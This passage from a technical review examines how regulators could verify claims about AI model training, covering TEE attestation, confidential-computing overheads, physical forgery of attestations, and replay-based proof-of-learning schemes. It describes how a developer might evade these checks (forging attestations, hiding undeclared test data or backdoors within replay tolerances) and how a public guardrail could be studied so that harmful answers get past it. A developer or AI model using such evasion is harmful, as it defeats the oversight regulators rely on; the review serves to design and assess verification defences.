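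Duddu and colleagues point out that attestation guarantees which computation took place, but not that it was correct. If a developer attests that it trained a model with a privacy-protecting algorithm, a bug in the code may still expose people's data. The hardware also cannot verify where a dataset came from, so Laminator lets a verifier combine attestations with certificates from an organisation that has examined the data.

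Aguirre and Millet describe AICert, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute developed with the company Mithril Security. It uses virtual TPMs on Microsoft's Azure cloud to measure the software on a machine, then binds the training code and data to the resulting weights. The prototype covers only fine-tuning on publicly available data, and no third party had audited it at the time of publication in 2024.

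One suggested use of AICert is to let a verifier confirm that fine-tuning added no copyrighted data or backdoors. But the certificate identifies the dataset only by its hash, so someone would still have to inspect the data.

### Attested audits and guardrails

A TEE can also make a benchmark score more credible. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for an auditor and a developer who don't trust each other. Both check that the TEE is running the agreed software. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and signs the score with hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the result goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model in another TEE, each answer includes an attestation that the audited model produced it.

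In the running example, the auditor could write a new test set and send it only to the TEE. The developer would never see the questions, so it couldn't have trained on them, and the score would be meaningful without any evidence about D.

The prototype runs a version of Llama 3.1 8B, with weights rounded to 4 bits, in Nitro Enclaves, which don't support GPUs. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. The model answered 51.4 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, while a 16-bit version on the GPU reached 58.9 per cent. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the rounding and to a difference in how much text the models could process. Their TEE can attest that a rounded model came from a particular original, but this doesn't make one model's score valid for the other.

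They also suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But a flaw in any of the products could expose the model and the test. Doing the same for training would mean paying for a second full run, which would probably produce different weights.

Jin and colleagues apply attestation to guardrails, which are programs that check an AI agent's actions or answers for safety. The developer puts a public guardrail and a private agent into a TEE. Each answer comes with a report showing that the guardrail processed it, and the user learns nothing about how the agent works. In the experiments, the agent sent its requests to GPT-5.1 on an outside server. The report covered how the agent made those requests, but not what happened on the server.

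The paper insists that nobody should advertise this as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails in its test, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe content. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also study it and design an agent that gets harmful answers past it.

The same distinction applies to training data. A developer could attest that a filter for dangerous material processed all of D before training, but a verifier would still need to know how much of that material the filter misses.

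## The cost and security record of attested training

In published measurements, training in TEEs takes from about 10 per cent longer than normal to more than 40 times as long. The highest figures come from an emulation, and tests on real machines fall within a much narrower range.

### Where the extra time goes

Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts data when it leaves a chip's package. Inside the GPU, the computing cores and attached memory work with unencrypted numbers, so matrix multiplication takes as long as usual. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found almost no effect on the speed of arithmetic and no increase in power use. The delays occur when data or commands move from one chip to another.

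A GPU can normally read the main processor's memory directly. In confidential mode that memory is private, so the processor has to encrypt the data and copy them to a shared staging area called the bounce buffer, where the GPU collects them. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU by this route. Using more processor threads didn't help, because only one core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that transfers by the fastest ordinary route slowed from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11. When training stays within one machine, most of the traffic runs between GPUs, so this loss matters less than it might seem.

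Confidential mode also slows the commands sent to the GPU. The processor sends a command to run each small program, or kernel, and a training step can involve thousands of them. On a single B200 GPU, Asad and Grunseid found that submitting a kernel took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.5 without it. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a test program that imitated a language model generating text, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long without such a recording and 4 per cent longer with one.

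GPUs that train a model together also have to exchange gradients or partial results over NVLink. On Blackwell, where Nvidia encrypts this traffic, Verma and Drean found that large transfers kept 89 per cent of their speed, but each exchange took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds. On Hopper the extra delay was 9 to 13 microseconds, even though Nvidia leaves NVLink unencrypted there. Encryption therefore can't be the main cause of the delay, and Verma and Drean attribute it to set-up work in Nvidia's closed firmware. The switches between Blackwell GPUs can normally save time by adding up gradients in transit, but they can't do this in confidential mode because they can't read the encrypted data.

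### Three sets of measurements

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied a common arrangement in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The GPUs then combine their gradients by passing pieces of them around a ring. With n GPUs, each GPU has to encrypt or decrypt 4 × (n − 1) messages per exchange. GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 142 exchanges per step, because the software sends gradients in small bundles while the backward pass is still running. On four GPUs, each GPU therefore performs

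4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704

encryptions and decryptions per step.

With four GPUs, a step took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. (The average can't be an ordinary mean, because the two GPT-2 models alone would bring that to 14.) With eight GPUs, GPT-2 XL took 81.8 times as long. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger bundles reduced the four-GPU figure to 3.03.

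Lee and colleagues emulated the protection between GPUs because Nvidia had not released a driver that supported several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. They wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt and authenticate each message, and compared this emulation with a real H100 in confidential mode. Training times differed by 13 to 16 per cent for image classifiers and by an average of 1.3 per cent for language models. But the comparison used a single GPU, so it didn't test the protection of gradients exchanged between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown.

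The emulation also differs from the machines Nvidia sells, since Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink and Blackwell's built-in encryption adds much less overhead. For GPT-2, each GPU processed only one text per step, so it did little computation relative to the encryption. The 41.6-fold slowdown shows what can happen when software encrypts many small messages, but it is a poor estimate for current hardware.

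The other two pairs of researchers used real machines with eight GPUs and Intel TDX, and compared training with the protection on and off. Verma and Drean report the loss of throughput, and Asad and Grunseid report the increase in time per step. The table converts all results to time. For example, an 18 per cent loss of throughput means the same work takes 1 / 0.82 = 1.22 times as long.

| Source | Hardware | Training | Time compared with unprotected training |
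|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | four GPUs, emulated protection | GPT-2 XL, default settings | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues | four GPUs, emulated protection | GPT-2 XL, larger bundles | 3.03 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit numbers | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | the same model, 8-bit numbers | 1.24 times |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s | mixture-of-experts model, 43 billion parameters | 1.11 times |
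| Verma and Drean | eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 1.22 times |
| Verma and Drean | eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 1.48 times |
| Verma and Drean | eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 1.27 times |
| Verma and Drean | eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 1.42 times |

Asad and Grunseid's headline slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent excludes their 8-bit run, which took 24 per cent longer with protection than without. They explain that 8-bit arithmetic shortens the calculations but not the exchanges, so the exchanges take up a larger share of each step. But their 8-bit run was slower than their 16-bit run even without protection, so it may not represent a well-tuned 8-bit system.

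Differences in workload explain part of the gap between the two sets of real measurements. LoRA reduces the arithmetic but leaves much of the communication and many of the commands. Verma and Drean found a larger slowdown for LoRA than for full fine-tuning on both machines. Asad and Grunseid's dense model took about 14 seconds per step, so fixed delays of a few microseconds matter less.

Hardware differences explain less, since the H200 and B300 results are similar even though only the B300 encrypts NVLink. Asad and Grunseid attribute their whole training overhead to encrypted exchanges between GPUs, but this can't explain the performance losses on the H200s.

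Software probably matters too. Asad and Grunseid used Megatron, a training library from Nvidia, while Verma and Drean used recipes from Nvidia's NeMo AutoModel. Nobody has run the same training job on both set-ups, so the contribution of each difference is unknown. Software can have a large effect on inference. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 34 to 39 per cent of its throughput because the program stopped to wait for every token. After they moved the waiting to a separate thread, a 72-billion-parameter model typically lost about 1 per cent.

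Verma and Drean also ran each training test only once in each mode. Asad and Grunseid warn that earlier jobs can leave a GPU in a bad state. In one case, this made a 2 per cent overhead look like 16 per cent until they restarted the machine.

Both pairs work for companies that sell confidential computing, Confidential.ai and Tinfoil, which benefit if customers believe the overhead is small. The pairs' figures also leave out some of the overhead. Asad and Grunseid exclude start-up and attestation, and Verma and Drean count only the steps after a warm-up period. Hashing the training data and signing reports would add to the totals. Engineers also lose some of their usual tools, because Nvidia disables detailed timing and profiling of GPU programs in confidential mode to prevent leaks.

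In the running example, a 13 per cent overhead would add about 570,000 chip-hours to the run's 4.4 million, and the 27 per cent overhead from the Llama test would add about 1.2 million. A zero-knowledge proof would take up to about 420 million chip-hours if its overhead matched FlashProve's for inference.

### Training across many machines

These estimates assume that a large run behaves like a run on eight GPUs, and none of the three groups measured training across several machines. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data through network cards that read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this on current hardware. Asad and Grunseid explain that the data have to pass from the GPU to its machine's main processor, then to the other machine's main processor and on to the other GPU. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the main processors to become the bottleneck.

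A rough calculation for the running example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each of the 2,048 machines holds a full copy of the model, divided among its eight GPUs. Each GPU then has gradients for 8.75 billion parameters, or 17.5 gigabytes at two bytes each. Combining them in a ring means sending almost twice that amount:

2 × 17.5 gigabytes = 35 gigabytes  
35 gigabytes / (10 gigabytes per second) = 3.5 seconds

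The arithmetic in a step takes about one second, so communication would limit the run's speed even if the two overlapped perfectly. If the developer instead divided each copy of the model among 16 machines, each GPU would send only about 2.2 gigabytes of gradients, which takes 0.22 seconds, though the machines would also have to exchange intermediate results. The overhead of a large attested run therefore depends heavily on how the developer divides the model, and a figure measured on a single machine could be far too low.

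Newer hardware that supports a standard called TDISP should help. TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU or network card into its protected area, so data can travel between them without the bounce buffer. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

### When the prover owns the data centre

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they forged attestations using physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, which they disclosed in October 2025. The forged reports carried Intel's highest trust status, and the researchers also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running programs without any protection.

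Neither chip maker treats this as a flaw it has to fix. In a notice also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated that its guarantees do not cover physical attacks of this type. The notice lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

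This exclusion makes sense for the typical cloud customer, who wants protection from other tenants and from the cloud operator's software. The customer trusts the operator to keep intruders out of the building and not to tamper with the machines. Intel (2025) advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how well the machine is physically protected.

A developer that proves a claim about training in its own data centre is both the prover and the operator, so it has a reason to cheat and can open any machine at any time. It also controls the guards and cameras that would stop an outsider. The verifier would be relying on a chip maker's guarantee that excludes this situation.

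Forging one machine's reports might be enough to make a false claim about data look true. In the running example, a compromised machine could train on test set T, and the other 2,047 machines would accept its gradients as long as its reports looked valid. Faking a claim about total computation this way is harder, because one machine contributes only a small part of the total.

Attestation from the developer's own machines still rules out cheating through software alone, provided that the TEE has no other flaw. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual points out in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that a physical attack in a guarded data centre requires several people to know about it, any of whom could become a whistleblower. Fewer people might need to know if the developer's management ordered the attack.

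### Checking where a machine is

After the disclosure, several projects that depend on TEEs began to ask for evidence of where a machine is and who controls it, which an attestation doesn't normally include. The Ritual engineer explains that anyone could run the firmware that Google publishes for its cloud on a machine in a basement and get a report that looked like one from Google's data centre.

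Google has since introduced a way to check whether a machine belongs to it, according to Flashbots, a company that develops blockchain software. Each Intel report comes with a certificate that contains a unique identifier for the machine's processor platform, which the verifier can look up in a registry that Google publishes. The check works only if Google maintains the registry honestly and keeps it up to date.

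Intel has designed a more general version, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. A data-centre operator signs a statement that it owns the machine with a certain identifier, and the verifier compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. Any operator, including a small hosting company, could sign such statements. When the Ritual engineer reviewed the scheme in 2026, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

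*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, a design that combines evidence from the chip maker with evidence from a separate security chip in the host machine. The two sets of measurements must agree, which makes it harder to combine valid reports from different machines. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) compares this design with Intel's, which is simpler but leaves out the software that runs the virtual machines. The combined design also checks that software, but operators have to do more work to adopt it.

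All three methods rely on the operator. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine from its data centre, and the machine would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the operator updated its records. If the developer is the operator, it can tamper with the machine without moving it, and a verified address would only show a regulator that the machine is in the developer's building.

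These methods are more useful when the developer rents its machines from an independent company. For example, a regulator could use Google's registry to confirm that a developer trained on Google's servers, which the developer cannot physically access. If Google made the claim about its own model, the prover would also be supplying the registry. The regulator would also need evidence that the GPUs are in the same machines, because the identifier belongs to the processor. Chuang and colleagues managed to use a GPU report from another computer as if it were their own.

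An independent operator may also have to obey its government. The Ritual engineer notes that US authorities can demand records from a cloud company and forbid it from telling the customer. A treaty body checking an American developer's claim may not regard an American cloud company as independent.

### Approved machines and inspections

A stricter approach is to keep a list of processors that someone has confirmed are in a secure place, and to accept reports only from those. Chuang and colleagues mention such lists as a possible defence. According to the Ritual engineer, every affected blockchain network that published a response either already restricted who could take part or began to.

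In the running example, a regulator would need a list of about 4,096 processors before training began, assuming two per machine, and would have to add replacements when machines failed. The list would stop the developer from bringing in a compromised machine from elsewhere but not from tampering with a listed one, so somebody would also have to watch the machines.

An alliance also called Proof of Cloud inspects data centres in person. iExec's *Proof of Cloud*, written by a company with an interest in the scheme, says that members check for protections such as guards and biometric locks. They then record the machines' identifiers in a registry, and several members must approve each entry. The Ritual engineer considers the project promising but early. Checking every processor by hand doesn't scale, and the alliance has not yet started its planned continuous monitoring.

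Inspectors who visit once see only the state of the machines on that day. To check a training claim, they would have to stay for the whole run or leave seals and cameras that the developer can't defeat. This may be feasible for an important run. On 16,384 GPUs at 40 per cent utilisation, the example run would take about 11 days, not counting TEE overhead.

The developer could also have extracted a signing key before the inspectors arrived. Resetting an Intel processor to its factory state gives it a new identifier. Under Intel's ownership scheme, the inspectors could watch the reset, have the new identifier endorsed and then seal the machine. Forged reports that carry the old identifier would no longer match a current endorsement.

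### New memory encryption

The remaining option is to make physical attacks harder. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said it can't change the memory encryption of its existing processors through an update. They expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future and call for research into stronger encryption that still works for the large memories of modern servers.

Some recent Intel processors have an optional integrity mode that, according to Intel (2026), stores a check value of 28 or 29 bits with each small block of memory and verifies it when reading the block. A random change would go unnoticed about once in 270 million attempts. The check values take up space that the memory otherwise uses to correct errors, which makes the machine somewhat less reliable, a drawback for a run on thousands of machines. In its October 2025 guidance, Intel recommended this mode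 against a different physical attack, Battering RAM, but not against TEE.fail.

Other researchers want to build chips that protect their keys even if someone opens the chip. One method derives the key from tiny physical variations in the chip, which probing tends to destroy. The Ritual engineer describes a four-year programme to develop such a signing chip, but a complete TEE based on open hardware still needs a feasibility study. Until such hardware exists, a verifier who relies on attestations from a developer's own data centre needs someone independent to control access to the machines.

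## Proof-of-learning and later methods that replay training

A verifier who doesn't want to rely on a chip maker or on guards at the developer's data centre can repeat part of the training and compare the result with the developer's records. Proof-of-learning, the original version, needs no special hardware, and the only change to the training program is extra logging. It proved insecure, and most later methods are attempts to repair it.

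### The 2021 scheme

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) aims to let the owner of a stolen model show a court who trained it, and to let a company that spreads training over other people's computers check the work done on them. For these purposes, it is enough if forging a training log takes at least as much computation as honest training. A regulator needs a stronger guarantee, because a developer that trained on forbidden data may be willing to spend extra computation to hide it.

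The log contains:

- the weights, saved every k steps;
- a list of the data points in each batch;
- hashes of those data points;
- the settings, such as the learning rate, the optimiser and the method for choosing the starting weights.

The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. It can keep the data private until the verifier asks for particular batches, because the hashes prevent it from substituting other data later.

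The verifier first checks the starting weights. If they came from another model, that model needs its own log, and so on back to a random start. If the prover says they were random, the verifier applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures whether a set of numbers looks like a sample from a stated distribution. At least one layer failed this test after an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and one step for the larger ResNet-50.

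Next, the verifier calculates how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. In every epoch (one pass through the data), it picks the Q largest moves. For each of them, it loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the k steps and accepts the result if

distance(replayed weights, recorded weights) ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest moves because joining the logs of two unrelated runs leaves a jump between them. In their experiments, the jump was much larger than any real update, so checking the largest move in each epoch always included it. Checking the same number of random steps would have had only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. But a forger can predict which steps a fixed rule will select, so Jia and colleagues suggest checking some random steps as well.

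The choice of k determines how the two parties share the costs. Jia and colleagues trained their networks for 200 epochs of 390 steps. If the verifier checks one interval per epoch, their formulas give:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints stored | Steps replayed | Share of the run replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 200 | 0.3% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 7,800 | 10% |
| 390 | 200 | 78,000 | 100% |

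Many developers already save a checkpoint every epoch, so the option in the last row requires no extra storage for them, but the verifier has to repeat the whole run.

Language models usually see most of their data only once, so a developer would have to define the intervals differently. In the running example, saving a 700-gigabyte checkpoint every 1,000 steps would require about 660 terabytes of storage. Replaying one interval would take about 4,700 chip-hours, or 0.1 per cent of the run.

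### Why the tolerance weakens the guarantee

Because of rounding differences between GPUs, the verifier has to accept some mismatch between the replayed and recorded weights. Jia and colleagues measured how large this mismatch gets when the starting weights and the order of the data stay the same. The table gives the distance between the two sets of weights as a share of the distance between two independently trained networks.

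| What the verifier replays | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| one step at a time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| the whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| the whole run, with deterministic software settings | 0.569 | 0.816 |

Replaying the whole run produces a network almost as far from the original as an unrelated one. The verifier therefore has to replay short intervals and choose a threshold δ that is larger than the error of an honest replay but well below 1. The right δ depends on the model, the data, the hardware and the length of the interval, so someone has to calibrate it each time.

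Any recorded weights within the tolerance pass, whatever caused the difference. Suppose that one checkpoint differs from the replay by 0.001 in each of 10,000 weights, and another differs by 0.1 in a single weight. The usual (Euclidean) distance is the same in both cases:

√(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1  
√(1 × 0.1²) = 0.1

The distance does not distinguish rounding noise, which tends to look like the 10,000 small differences, from a deliberate change, which might be concentrated in a few weights. The verifier also starts each replay from the recorded weights, not from the weights that honest training would have reached, so deviations can accumulate over many intervals even if none exceeds δ.

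The tolerance also means the verifier can't check the log by comparing hashes alone, so the prover has to hand over the weights.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training, but part of their argument was a conjecture they supported with experiments. Later researchers produced logs that passed verification without doing the honest training.

### Which criteria can separate honest from forged records

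Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, blame these failures on researchers testing for a feature that honest records had in experiments, without showing that every forged record must lack it. This applies to schemes that repeat training steps and to a newer scheme that ignores the data and only checks whether statistics of the checkpoints look normal. Chang and colleagues defeated that newer scheme.

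They then tried to work out what a forger can't avoid. In their model, a training record consists of a method for choosing the starting weights, a training algorithm, a sequence of checkpoints and the data. The model allows a limited amount of random noise at each training step. They set aside attacks that existing checks already catch and attacks beyond a forger's means. In the remaining attacks, the forger manipulates either the training algorithm or the data.

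For manipulated algorithms, they prove that

I(D; T) > I(D′; T′)

where D and T are the data and checkpoints of an honest record, and D′ and T′ are those of a forged one. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. In an honest record, the checkpoints depend more strongly on the data. A forger who fabricates data instead ends up with data that do not follow the same distribution as real data.

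Nobody can measure mutual information accurately for a large network, because the checkpoints contain too many numbers. Chang and colleagues therefore derive a testable criterion that covers both cases. If the algorithm and checkpoints are honest, a verifier can use them to reconstruct realistic data that lead from one checkpoint to the next. Data reconstructed from a forged record either fail to reproduce the checkpoints or don't resemble real data.

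To apply the criterion, the verifier starts at a recorded checkpoint and adjusts a set of synthetic examples until training on them ends close to a later checkpoint. It then trains new models on the synthetic examples and measures their accuracy on real test data. The prover never has to reveal its training data. In experiments on standard networks, the method resisted the attacks that had defeated earlier schemes, and it worked better for larger models and more complex datasets.

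The analysis is less useful for a training claim, because it has the verifier compare the records of rival claimants and accept the one that leads to the highest accuracy, while a regulator usually has only one record. It also assumes that the forger stole the model, but the developer in the running example did train its model. If the developer left only test set T out of the log, nearly everything in the record would be real, and the analysis gives no reason to expect the record to look forged.

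### Fixing the seed and testing for brief overfitting

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud address what data a model was trained on, rather than who trained it. They call a solution a proof-of-training-data. The proof must withstand a prover willing to use any feasible amount of computation, whereas Jia and colleagues considered only forgers who wanted to do less work than the original training. The prover gives the verifier its data, code and checkpoints. Choi and colleagues don't claim that their checks are provably secure.

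Their first change is to calculate the random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents, and r is a 32-bit number the developer chooses, to allow several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document gives unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order. This makes it very hard to construct a second dataset that leads to the same model, because a forger can't know in advance what the weights will be when training reaches each document.

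The verifier can regenerate the starting weights exactly, which is better evidence than the 2021 scheme's test of initial weights, a test Choi and colleagues consider too loose. In the running example, regenerating them would support the claim that the developer started from random weights.

Their second change uses a habit of language models. For a short time after training on a document, a model predicts it better than comparable text. Choi and colleagues measure this with

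M(d, W) = average error on held-out texts − error on document d

for a model with weights W. Suppose that the average error on held-out texts falls from 3.20 at one checkpoint to 3.18 at the next, while the error on document d falls from 3.21 to 3.08. M then rises from −0.01 to 0.10, which suggests that the developer used d between these checkpoints.

They trained GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, M was highest at the checkpoint right after the model had seen the documents, then declined slowly. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of public models whose developers have published the exact order of the training data. It was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter version than in the 70-million-parameter version. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

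The test needs only forward passes on a small sample. With a sample of 1 per cent of the documents, the new checks took 1.3 per cent as much computation as training. That would be about 57,000 chip-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model, and the verifier could check every interval instead of a few.

The verifier can use the same measurements to check whether the developer skipped documents that it claims to have used. It first finds the range that contains the lowest tenth of the increases in M for held-out texts. A skipped document behaves like a held-out text, so it has a 10 per cent chance of falling in that range. If the developer skipped half of the documents in an interval, at least 5 per cent of all the documents in that interval should fall in the range. If only 2 per cent do, the developer skipped at most about 20 per cent.

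Choi and colleagues tried this with 0, 5, 50 and 95 per cent of the documents missing from an interval, and the estimate consistently distinguished the complete version from the others. A high estimate does not prove that documents are missing, so the verifier would replay that interval to check. The test also exposes logs made by joining two separate runs, because the model shows no memorisation of the documents logged before the join.

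### The weakness on undeclared additions

A verifier can't test whether a model remembers a document that the verifier doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 per cent more text to one training interval, the memory test showed no difference. The addition was detectable because the weights moved further than in neighbouring intervals. Adding 5 per cent of a different kind of data, computer code from GitHub, had a similar effect.

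These are large additions, since an interval in their run contained about 490 million tokens and 5 per cent of that is roughly 25 million. In the running example, an interval of 1,000 steps contains 16 billion tokens, and all of T is 5 million, or 0.03 per cent of the interval. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors planted in the data. The method gives good evidence that the developer trained on most of D, but little evidence about whether the developer ever trained on T.

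The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because a developer can't calculate a seed from data that don't exist yet. It can't detect very small changes to the weights, which could also create a backdoor.

Researchers disagree about how secure the replay-based methods are after these repairs. Choi and colleagues said their defences caught every attack published by 2023, but two years later Chang and colleagues wrote that a known weakness of such methods remained unresolved.

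### Exact replay

Because the tolerance causes so much of the trouble, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh try to remove it in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer calculates with more digits than it needs, rounds the intermediate results and records its rounding decisions. The rounding usually removes the tiny differences between two different GPUs' results.

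The rounded results differ only if the original result lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. If one GPU calculates 0.12499 and another 0.12501, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.12 and 0.13. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such cases, and the verifier rounds the same way. The verifier should follow the record only if its own result is also close to the halfway point, because a dishonest trainer could otherwise use the record to change the outcome.

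If replay is exact, the verifier can compare hashes and set the tolerance to zero. But a verifier that replays only some intervals can still miss a false step in the others.

### Replay by several trainers and a referee

*Verde* (2025) avoids this problem through refereed delegation, in which several trainers run the same job and a referee steps in only if their results differ.

The referee can settle a dispute between two trainers without repeating the whole run. It asks both for a hash of their weights and optimiser state at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the first disagreement comes later in the run; otherwise it comes earlier. The referee keeps halving the part that contains the first disagreement until one step remains. Since 2^20 is about 1.05 million, 20 rounds are enough to find that step among the 940,000 in the running example. The referee then repeats that step, or only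 the disputed operation within it, to see who was wrong.

This works only if honest trainers get identical results, so *Verde* includes a library called RepOps that makes the arithmetic deterministic.

As long as at least one trainer is honest, the referee will find even a single false step that affects the result. If the developer secretly trained on T in one step, which random sampling would almost certainly miss, an honest trainer working from D would end up with different weights.

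But the job has to run at least twice. For the example run, somebody would need to pay for another 4.4 million chip-hours, and the second trainer would need a copy of D. *Verde* describes the approach as a middle ground between fully verified training, which is expensive, and heuristic methods, which are insecure. It adds that practical use requires trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented the same data centre, and someone to pay them for answering the referee as well as for training. A treaty body might choose trainers from rival states, which would have little reason to collude, although the developer would probably object to giving them its data.

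### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, a paper from June 2026, keep a tolerance but define it more carefully. Their system is for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune an existing model. It works as follows:

1. The customer publishes the starting model, the data, the training procedure and the allowed differences.
2. The provider trains the model, saves its state every s steps and commits to these states with a Merkle root.
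3. A random number that nobody knew beforehand selects some of the intervals.
4. A committee replays those intervals on its own hardware.
5. The committee calculates the gradient at the replayed weights and at the provider's recorded weights, using the same batch, and compares the two.

Su and colleagues prefer comparing gradients to comparing weight updates because some steps in computing an update, such as limiting its size, can hide a deviation. The committee sorts the differences between individual entries of the two gradients and checks many points along the sorted list, such as the median and the 90th percentile, rather than a single overall distance. Each point has its own limit, so a few large differences can't go unnoticed among millions of small ones.

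Su and colleagues set the limits by repeating honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and recording the largest differences. In use, they multiply these by three as a safety margin. Honest differences were usually largest at the start of training, so a short early run was enough to set the limits. The committee can compare a random sample of entries instead of all of them. For a model with about 25 million entries, a sample of 200,000 gave almost the same limits and reduced the calculation time from 7.3 seconds to 0.04.

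The tests covered language, image-classification and image-generation models. Even without the safety margin, the limits rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps. With the safety margin, limits from one dataset rejected at most 1.1 per cent of honest steps when applied to another.

In the attack tests, a provider skipped part of the work, used outdated gradients, computed at lower precision or altered the data. Another attacker knew the limits and tried to change selected model answers while staying within them. None of these attacks succeeded against OVIG. The attacker who knew the limits defeated the 2021 proof-of-learning scheme in at least one setting, even when the verifier could check every step. The same attacker also defeated the method of Choi and colleagues in at least one setting.

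Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced storage by a factor of 1,996, and OVIG still detected all the attacks. The total overhead was 14.3 per cent, excluding the one-off experiments used to set the limits. According to Su and colleagues, the extra computation is less than a quarter of what an earlier deterministic method needs.

These results come from fine-tuning runs, most of which trained only a small share of the weights. Replaying 2,000 steps of the example run would take about 9,400 chip-hours, and each committee member would have to do this for every selected interval. OVIG also makes the data and the starting model public, assumes that most committee members are honest, and doesn't address attacks on the optimiser state.

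Because the committee checks only some intervals, OVIG relies on a deposit to deter cheating. Honest work pays better than cheating if

(p − e) × (R + L) > S + (1 − p) × V

where p is the chance of catching the cheat, e the chance of wrongly rejecting honest work, R the provider's fee, L the deposit it loses, S the training cost it saves by cheating and V any other benefit from getting away with it. Suppose that p is 10 per cent, e is 0.5 per cent, the fee is $1 million, cheating saves $200,000 and the other benefit is worth $500,000. The deposit then has to be more than about $5.8 million. A hidden backdoor in a widely used model could be worth far more than $500,000, and no affordable deposit might then be enough.

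### Training Witnesses: a record of every step

In OVIG and the earlier methods, an outsider does the replay and needs GPUs and access to the data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) moves the replay to the developer's own machines. A separate program runs beside the training, records every step, and immediately repeats a random 1 per cent of them. The verifier only has to check the finished record. Because the same chips repeat these steps with the same compiled program, the results should match exactly, which avoids the problem of differences between GPUs.

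For each step, the program records short fingerprints of the data, and of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. It then derives a random number from these entries to decide whether to repeat the step. The developer therefore has to commit to a result before finding out whether the program will check it.

The program signs each record with a single-use key, then hashes that key to get the next one. Hashes can't be reversed, so someone who obtained a later key couldn't use it to sign an earlier record.

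The training procedure can stay secret because the record contains only its hash. But the program measures the size of the procedure's code, since a developer could otherwise hide undeclared training data in it.

### Sketching the weights

Hashing all the weights at every step would take too long. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hash the result, which they call a sketch. A simplified example shows why this catches small changes. Take a row of three weights and record two numbers:

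a = w₁ + w₂ + w₃  
b = w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃

Changing one weight changes a. Raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 leaves a unchanged but lowers b by 1. Any change to only one or two of the weights alters at least one of the two numbers. In general, if the sketch keeps l numbers for a row, a change must affect at least l + 1 of the row's weights to go undetected.

The optimiser state gets a different fingerprint with fresh random numbers at each step. Each round of the calculation misses a change with probability at most 1/2, so T rounds all miss it with probability at most 2^−T, plus a negligible chance that the final hash fails.

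### Asking whether a text was in the data

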